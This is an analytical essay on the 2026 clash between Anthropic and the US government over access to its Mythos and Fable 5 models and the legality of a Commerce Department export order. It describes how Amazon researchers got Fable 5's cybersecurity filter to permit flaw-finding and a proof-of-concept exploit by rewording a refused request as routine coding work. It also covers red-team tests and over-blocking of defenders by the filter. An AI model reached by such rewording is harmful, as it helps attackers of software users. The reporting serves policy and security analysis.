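Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentioned talks with officials but presented the decision as its own, and it tied any wider release to better safeguards rather than official approval. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic told officials what it had already decided. But Hassett's account suggests that at least one senior official thought the government had a say in when the public would get such a model.

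Officials also wanted to use Mythos Preview. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was still in court when Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House was discussing using the model across the federal government. Agencies began testing it, along with other companies' most capable cyber models, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain designation. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Axios that agencies seek such exceptions because they do not want to be bound by the Pentagon's failed negotiation. Hegseth had not softened his position, and told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic.

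On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to about 120. Lowenkron and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg, confirmed the objection with an anonymous administration official. The reasons are less certain. The Journal's sources cited security and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hindering the government's use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and called its talks with the government collaborative, but it did not dispute that the White House objected.

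If the Journal's sources were right, the administration wanted to protect its own access to a model made by a company that the Pentagon had excluded as a risk. The objection had no legal force. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, roughly twice as many as it had proposed in April, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners and the government. It did not say whether the White House had changed its mind.

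### Restraint and its consequences

For Anthropic's supporters, the episode showed that a developer can limit access responsibly without a government order. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, backed the decision on the day it was announced. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argued that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have caused chaos. The government later gave this view some indirect support. When it partly relaxed the June order, it first let a selected group of more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. Bove compares this to Anthropic's approach in April.

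This argument holds for a single company's conduct. Anthropic acted faster than any regulator could have, and it accepted a commercial cost. But it could not stop OpenAI from selling a model with similar abilities, and its own restraint depended on a judgement it was free to change.

The episode also suggests that developers' public warnings can give officials grounds to act. In April Anthropic wrote that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for national security. On 22 May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. On 2 June it repeated that it had yet to develop such safeguards, and a week later it released Fable 5 to the public behind new filters.

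Anthropic may well have finished and tested those filters while it was still publishing cautious statements, but an official who had believed the 2 June statement had good reason to ask what had changed in seven days. Anthropic's warnings made the order easier to defend, but they may not have caused it. The bank meeting shows that senior officials took these warnings seriously in April. The evidence that they relied on them in June is much weaker, because the Commerce Department's reported reason for the order was the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models.

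## The Fable 5 order and the dispute over its safety filter

The June order took Fable 5 out of public use three days after its release. Anthropic and the government broadly agree on the sequence of events but disagree about what officials asked the company to do, whether it refused, and how dangerous the gap Amazon's researchers had found in the model's safety filter was.

### Distrust before the launch

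The government knew Fable 5 was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials several times about the planned release and nobody had objected. A person close to the company went further in Dawn, saying the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who say officials told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the 2 June executive order on reviewing new models. Officials may therefore have expected more deference than a voluntary scheme required.

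Access to Mythos Preview had also caused friction. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. They cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

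The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, at least one agency wanted controls before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its launch and found a way past the safety filter, and Amazon promptly reported the flaw to Anthropic. It is not clear why they ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations.

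On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the two spoke that day. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

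Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on when the government first contacted Anthropic. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat". Amodei then argued with officials by phone that the bypass was narrow. Politico reported that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

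The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 pm, and Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, while keeping its older models online.

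### What officials asked Anthropic to do

The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and its former AI czar, posted the most detailed version of the government's case on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. Unnamed officials gave further details to Axios and Fox Business, and people close to Anthropic disputed several of those details.

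| Point in dispute | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials explain the problem? | Sacks: a trusted partner found a jailbreak, and the administration asked Amodei to deal with it | The letter gave no specific details, and the government offered only "verbal evidence" |
| Did Anthropic refuse a fix? | Sacks: Amodei declined either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model | A source: it never refused a fix, and the first call only asked it to take the model down |
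| Could officials reach Amodei? | An official: the company said he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | A source: there was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| What had testers found? | Administration officials: Amazon and five other companies found a way to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | Its understanding was that the government had received one potential jailbreak, a narrow one |
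| Had a Chinese group got access? | A source told the news outlet Semafor that suspicion of this was part of the reason for the order | A spokesperson: the White House did not raise it in talks about the jailbreak |

When Anthropic complained about missing details, it probably knew what Amazon had done but seems to have lacked an explanation of why the government considered this a threat to national security. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It had also sent Amazon's report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who writes that the order then took everyone by surprise.

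The two accounts of the refusal may describe the same phone calls. Anthropic did not take the model down voluntarily, and nobody on its side claims otherwise. If officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal within 90 minutes, they were in practice asking for a withdrawal, because the new filter that eventually satisfied them took much longer to produce. Anthropic could still have paused Fable 5 for a few days while it worked on a filter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". A pause would have harmed Anthropic less than the order did, although the company could not have known that at 1 pm on Friday.

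Sacks wrote that the administration acted reluctantly, and he denied that the earlier Pentagon dispute played any part. Reece (2026), a blogger who quotes the post, suspects that the mistrust created by that dispute had some influence.

The claim about the five other companies has the least support. None of these accounts names the companies or describes their tests. The companies do seem to have called officials, but they could have been passing on a concern without having found anything themselves.

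The suspicion about China is also hard to assess, because the Semafor report has been interpreted in different ways. Tom's Hardware takes it to mean that a China-linked group had reached Mythos, while Nolan takes it to mean that such a group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. These would be different failures, since someone could reach Mythos through a partner's leaked account without defeating a filter. Nolan adds that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had.

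### Where the filter draws its lines

Fable 5's filter sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as hiding code from antivirus software. It blocks them anyway because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. The high-risk category includes security tests of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems.

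A request to repair code is hard to classify. Repairing simple or already identified flaws counts as benign, but the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and the risk of that step depends on how hard the flaw is to find. The filter may have little information when the request arrives. It can also check the reply, but it still has to estimate whether another model would have found the same flaw.

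Anthropic dealt with this kind of uncertainty by widening the safety margin, which disrupted some legitimate work. It said at launch that its filters triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes requests the filters were right to block, so it is only an upper limit on how often they were wrong. The figure is also an average over all users. Someone who drafts letters with Fable 5 will rarely trigger the cybersecurity filter, while a security engineer could trigger it many times a day.

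Before the launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could restart whenever the filter blocked it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than the company's earlier public models did, although the tasks were mostly simple.

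These are useful tests of whether someone can get a harmful request past the filter. They provide less evidence about requests that look harmless and usually are.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to find and fix flaws in code. Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, described the report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 declined one version of the task but accepted another worded more like ordinary programming work. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

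Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only that the model had identified known, minor flaws. On 30 June the company wrote that the model had identified a number of flaws and, in one case, had produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that several people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on demonstrations of this kind. Security teams call such a demonstration a "proof of concept" and use it to understand a flaw and confirm that a repair works, but an attacker can use it as the starting point for an exploit.

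The first statement was therefore incomplete on the point that apparently worried Amazon most. Anthropic may not have considered one demonstration significant, or it may have rushed the statement, which it published within hours of receiving the letter. Either way, an official who had read Amazon's report could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was playing it down.

It also matters how much of the work the model did, because an attacker gains more from a model that produces working code directly than from one whose answers a skilled person has to finish. Moussouris describes people turning the model's output into test scripts over several steps, whereas Anthropic says the model itself wrote the demonstration. Both accounts could be accurate if the report included several experiments.

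### A cyber weapon or routine repair work

Sacks described the bypass as a way to reach Mythos 5's unrestricted abilities through the consumer product. He considered a bypass that lets someone operate a cyber weapon serious almost by definition. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyber weapon. Administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Axios' sources said only that Amazon had gained access to "portions" of the Mythos model that posed a threat.

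Anthropic responded by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models the company listed could also produce the same demonstration of the single flaw, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already several generations behind. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had reached only into the safety margin.

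That conclusion is slightly too generous by Anthropic's categories. The company puts writing exploits in the high-risk category and says that it blocks Fable 5 from generating them automatically. A demonstration of how to exploit a flaw is at least close to that category, even if any model could have written this one. Anthropic calls the behaviour "a borderline case". The filter appears to have let through an output that it should probably have stopped, though the retests suggest that this output did little harm.

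Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and denies that there was any real bypass. She argues that defenders need a model that finds a flaw, repairs it and tests the repair, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She therefore predicted in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". But Fable 5 refused one wording of a task and accepted another, so it is hard to say that nothing was bypassed. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to spot flaws in someone else's software. Moussouris's argument works better as a criticism of which requests Anthropic had chosen to block.

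She is well qualified to assess the report. She helped set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She has also long criticized export controls on security tools, and she received the report from Anthropic, though Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she says the company is not paying her. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", which may explain why her review did not persuade officials but has no bearing on whether she was right.

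About 100 other security experts had signed an open letter against the order by 15 June, though Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. If his description is accurate, it supports the claim that weaker models already give attackers similar help, and suggests that those models' safeguards are inadequate.

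One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat, because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that a weaker model can find the same easy flaw, because Fable 5 has further capabilities that the weaker model lacks.

The retests only partly answer that argument. They show that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but the researchers had chosen those flaws themselves. Someone else could have tried the technique on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The filter might have blocked those attempts, since Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding very complex flaws, or it might have treated them as more repair work. Anthropic could test this by using the same technique on much harder code, with the original filter in place, and comparing the results with Opus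 4.8's. It has not described such a test, and the government has not shown that the technique worked on harder flaws. Sacks's claim that the bypass gave access to a cyber weapon depends on evidence that nobody has made public.

### The unpublished evidence

Amazon's report appears to remain unpublished. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told Sy and Hudgins of PBS on 16 June that little had come out about what had alarmed Amazon's researchers, and that many experts who had seen the report considered the order an overreaction. A day or so earlier, Moussouris had written that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. More people may have received it in between. The public must still rely on descriptions from Anthropic, an expert whom Anthropic consulted, and officials defending their decision.

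The report could settle some of the open questions. According to Moussouris, the researchers gave the same tasks to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, so their results should show whether the weaker Opus did as well as Fable 5 without relying on Anthropic's retests. A version with the prompts removed would give outsiders most of what they need and be of little use to an attacker.

Anthropic has also not said how often each model succeeded in its retests, so a model that produced the demonstration once in fifty attempts would count the same as one that produced it every time. The government has not published its evidence of Chinese access or what the five other companies told it. These gaps do not make either side's account false. Officials may have good reasons to keep intelligence about China secret, but those reasons apply much less to a test on open-source code.

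### How access returned

Senior Anthropic engineers travelled to Washington over the weekend after the order. On Monday 15 June they met Commerce Department officials and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, and cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Anthropic had said in its statement that no developer could currently promise this, and many AI security experts agree.

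The government eventually accepted much less, and restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic said these organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in a statement quoted in Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026).

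Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the model would reach people who should not have it. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. His letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios noted at the time that it was not clear how Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak concerns.

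Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations. Although no licence was required, the company said it was still coordinating with the government about access for other members of Project Glasswing, including foreign ones.

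#### The new filter

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved filter that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, not to variations that an attacker might try next. Anthropic has not said how many attempts it tested. To find other weaknesses, the company opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

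Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but has not published the size of the increase. Moussouris argued in a second post, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that she had predicted this, because routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She expects that most organisations that need such help will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also fears that other American developers will adopt oversensitive filters to avoid facing export controls themselves.

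Her prediction was half right. Anthropic found a way to block the technique, but the fix also blocked more harmless requests from defenders. Anthropic may be able to reduce these false alarms, since it later narrowed Fable 5's biology filter to block far fewer harmless questions. That may be harder in cybersecurity, where so many requests could help either attackers or defenders.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment, so the phrase comes from the company it favours. But Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by misreporting the department's own experts on the day the department lifted its controls. If its account is accurate, government testers thought highly of the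 original filter as well, and the order did not rest on a general finding that the safeguards were weak.

#### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced four commitments to the government.

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
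- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic describes these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Some clearly continue earlier work, such as testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government before the launch. The promises of dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" go further, but Anthropic gave no figures or deadlines for them.

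None of the four gives the government a veto over a release. In his letter of 26 June, however, Lutnick refers to a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without explaining what he means by "releases". If officials believe they now have a say in when a model is released, the same misunderstanding could recur at the next launch.

### Whether the order achieved anything

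The order changed Anthropic's behaviour. At launch, the company planned to narrow its filters and reduce false alarms. On 12 June it was still arguing that the bypass was minor. By the end of the month it had trained a filter that blocked more, and had promised the government earlier access and more resources. Without pressure, it probably would not have made its filter stricter so soon, since it considered the model's behaviour harmless. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass presented the outcome as a quick success, saying that two weeks of work had protected security and American leadership in AI.

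There is much less evidence that the new filter made anyone safer. When it blocks the reported technique, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's retests. An attacker who tried Amazon's tasks today might therefore get the same result from Opus 4.8, and could also use GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. The filter would provide real protection only if the technique also worked on flaws beyond Opus 4.8's abilities, and neither side has said publicly whether it does.

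The shutdown certainly harmed people whom nobody suspected of anything. The public lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and American cyber defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, while attackers could still use other models.

A slower approach might have produced the same filter. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the technique, and Sacks considered the problem easy to resolve. Officials could have given the company several days to tighten the filter and threatened an order if it failed. They told Politico that they used export controls as a last resort, after asking Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A few hours is little time to try the alternatives, but the speed would be easier to justify if officials had reason to think that someone was already exploiting the bypass.

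On the public evidence, the order looks disproportionate as a response to the jailbreak, but the jailbreak explains only part of what the government did. Vetted partners already had access to Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filter, so nobody needed Amazon's technique to use the model's full abilities. A fear that foreign military intelligence might obtain the model through one of those partners would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, and why Lutnick returned it first to a list of American institutions. Improving Fable 5's filter could not have addressed that concern. The order gave the government control over who held Mythos 5 while it reviewed the list, but outsiders cannot tell whether that control prevented anything without the evidence about the South Korean company or the suspected Chinese group.

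## Whether the Fable 5 order was lawful and fairly made

No court ruled on the June order, because the Anthropic customer that sued over it dropped the case once the government lifted the controls. The legal dispute is mostly about whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses a model that never leaves the company's servers. The dispute over fairness is about how officials reached the decision and why they applied it to one company.

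### What the letter required

The Commerce Department sent its letter privately, but reporters had copies within days. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central sentence, in which Lutnick told Amodei to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located".

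Anthropic would have had to file its applications through BIS's online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The requirement would last until the department revised or withdrew it in another letter. Business Law Today's *Current Month (June 2026)* (2026) notes that criminal penalties under the export statute run up to twenty years in prison. Those penalties help explain why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone rather than risk leaving some foreign users with access.

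Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters said he noted a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Both accounts can be right if he stated the finding the regulation requires but left out the facts behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* supports this reading, since it criticises the letter for not explaining which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

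### The legal authority, step by step

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. To restrict a model under these regulations, the government needs an item they cover, the power to require a licence for it, and a transaction that counts as an export or transfer.

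Lutnick cited two provisions as authority for the order. One, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is part of the 2018 Act and allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, contains an "is informed" power. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for, or divert it to, military intelligence in a listed country such as China, Russia or Venezuela. Mayer Brown points out that this power extends to any item the regulations cover, even if it is not on BIS's control list. This was useful to Lutnick because BIS had told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce its only listed control on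 model weights.

BIS has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but the Fable 5 letter was unusually broad. Such letters often come before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

The simplest kind of export is sending an item out of the country. Under the regulations' deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A "foreign person" is someone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a French citizen with a green card is not one. Many accounts of the order refer simply to "foreign nationals", a term that would include that French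 citizen.

### A foreign engineer and a foreign customer

Suppose a Canadian engineer works for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa and handles Fable 5's weights. A second Canadian writes software in Toronto and sends prompts to Fable 5 over the internet.

The engineer is the easier case for the government. The weights are themselves technology, so giving her access to them is probably a release to a foreign person, which makes it a deemed export to Canada. The Harvard Law Review essay reaches the same conclusion about access, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. A safety filter makes no difference because she works with the model directly.

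Even here, the government would have to connect her access with a risk of diversion to a listed country, and Canada is not one. Rozenshtein also warns that such a control could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

The customer in Toronto sends text to a server and gets text back, but never receives the weights. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. By that standard, Anthropic has not released the model to him. The result should be the same if he sends his prompts while visiting San Francisco.

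The reply does cross the border, however. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein argues that this could cover a reply that helps someone build software for cyberattacks. Anthropic may therefore have exported technology if the customer receives such a reply, though almost certainly not if he only receives help with a billing program.

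| What the government treats as the export | The engineer | The customer | Does the filter matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Probably covered | Not covered | No |
| Dangerous replies | Covered for those replies | Covered for those replies | Yes, because it decides how many get through |
| Any use of the running model | Covered | Covered only if BIS can regulate remote access | It affects whether a total ban is justified |

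Anthropic had to cut off customers like the one in Toronto because the letter covered any use by a foreigner. Coverage that broad relies on the reading of export law with the least support. Mayer Brown describes the order as novel in two ways, since Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item, or treated access to a model as an export.

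### Why the filter matters to the legal question

If the government's concern is dangerous replies, the legal case depends partly on the technical question that divided Anthropic and the White House, which was whether the filter reliably blocks those replies. If it does, a licence would have very little to control, and the ban would mostly have stopped foreigners from getting harmless answers, which the government has no obvious power to license.

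If people can get past the filter, Anthropic cannot know in advance which customer will receive a dangerous reply. That makes a ban on all foreign access easier to defend as a precaution, which is how Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend it. This defence is weak for Fable 5 on the public evidence, because nobody has shown that Amazon's technique produced anything that weaker models could not produce.

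The argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied to vetted partners without the cybersecurity filters. Those partners could expect the model to write exploits on request, so a foreign partner might well receive controlled information. But Lutnick's letter imposed the same requirement on both models.

The Harvard Law Review essay also notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the two models by name, without mentioning particular outputs or saying which controlled items the models might help someone build. So a court might not let the government defend the ban with a theory about the models' outputs, especially outputs they had not yet produced.

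### Arguments that the order was lawful

Export controls have applied to software and technical information for decades, so an AI model can fall under them even though it is not a physical product. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive. She argues that officials who believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later, because they can lift a mistaken ban but cannot take back a capability that has already spread.

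This is a good argument for a short emergency measure, but it weakens as officials get time to check the facts and narrow the order. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the letter did not commit the department to any review.

The stated fear was also plausible. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal theory, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. BIS had already warned in May 2025 that training AI models for Chinese companies could support military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The most specific evidence would be the suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes it to one unnamed person.

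The government could also argue that offering access to a model amounts to gradually releasing it, because a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this, so it would have trouble dismissing the risk in court.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled person can, with a lot of effort, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not treat sharing object code as a release. By the same reasoning, answering a prompt should not count as a release just because distillation is possible. Distillation also takes many prompts, so the risk of it would more easily justify limits on suspicious accounts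 than a ban on every foreign customer.

### Arguments that it was not

BIS's own record is the biggest obstacle for the government. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June. An agency can change its position, but Lutnick's letter applied the opposite view to one company without a public explanation.

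The House also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. A bill that has not become law is limited evidence of what an older law means. But BIS had lobbied for this one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

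The ban also fit the military intelligence rule poorly. That rule concerns specific countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The government could reply that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency can open an account through a company in another country. That risk is a better reason to check foreign customers than to exclude all of them, including friendly governments. The order cut off UK AISI while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

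The June letter had neither a technical threshold nor an exception for allies. BIS had drawn finer distinctions in its January 2025 rule on model weights, which applied to unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that under this rule BIS would normally have approved licences for Canada, Britain, Japan and other close partners and refused most others.

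Officials also gave reasons that do not fit an export control. On the night of the order, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). American hackers could attack those systems too, yet the letter did not restrict American users. A former administration official told Fox Business that the controls would be hard to remove if Anthropic kept dismissing the government's concerns, which makes the controls sound partly like a way to win the argument over the filter.

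The free-speech arguments are less convincing. The export rules exempt published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could use this exemption because Fable 5 was widely available. But Anthropic had offered the public a service and kept the software behind it secret. The company could not easily claim that answering prompts publishes the model but does not release it. The government would have a similar difficulty, because if answering prompts does release the model, Anthropic had already been releasing Fable 5 to the public for three days.

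The law on economic sanctions has a separate exemption for "informational materials" such as books and films. A model's answers might qualify, but Lutnick did not rely on that law. He may have had good reason to avoid it, even though American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

A control on the weights would probably survive a legal challenge, and a licence requirement for certain dangerous replies might survive one too. The ban on all foreign use is much harder to defend. It depends on treating remote access as an export, though BIS had said for years that it was not one, and on a regulation meant for a short list of countries.

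### Questions from the House

On 18 June, Democratic members of Congress Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and their Republican colleagues Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what standard the department had applied and what guidance other developers could use to judge whether their own models might face similar restrictions.

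The members asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the bodies that did them. They asked whether other models, including ones with published weights, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the controls lifted.

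The members' most pointed legal question concerned section 4817(b)(2)(B), which they read as requiring the department to consult other agencies and give public notice before it controls something as an emerging technology. They asked whether Lutnick had done so and, if not, what allowed him to skip those steps. They requested a reply by 26 June, and he partly relaxed the order on that date.

### Kessler's testimony

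At a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

That explains why Lutnick could use section 744.22 alone, but it does not answer the members' question about section 4817, the other authority he had cited. If they are right about section 4817, the department could have broken that section's rules while following those for section 744.22. The order might still have stood, but only on section 744.22, the provision about military intelligence.

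Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether the order came from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's warning to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, saying it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

The government may well have had its own assessment, since it had helped test Fable 5 before the launch. But no such assessment had led the department to stop the release, and the letter came one day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Amazon's finding probably prompted the order, even if earlier government work supplied part of the justification.

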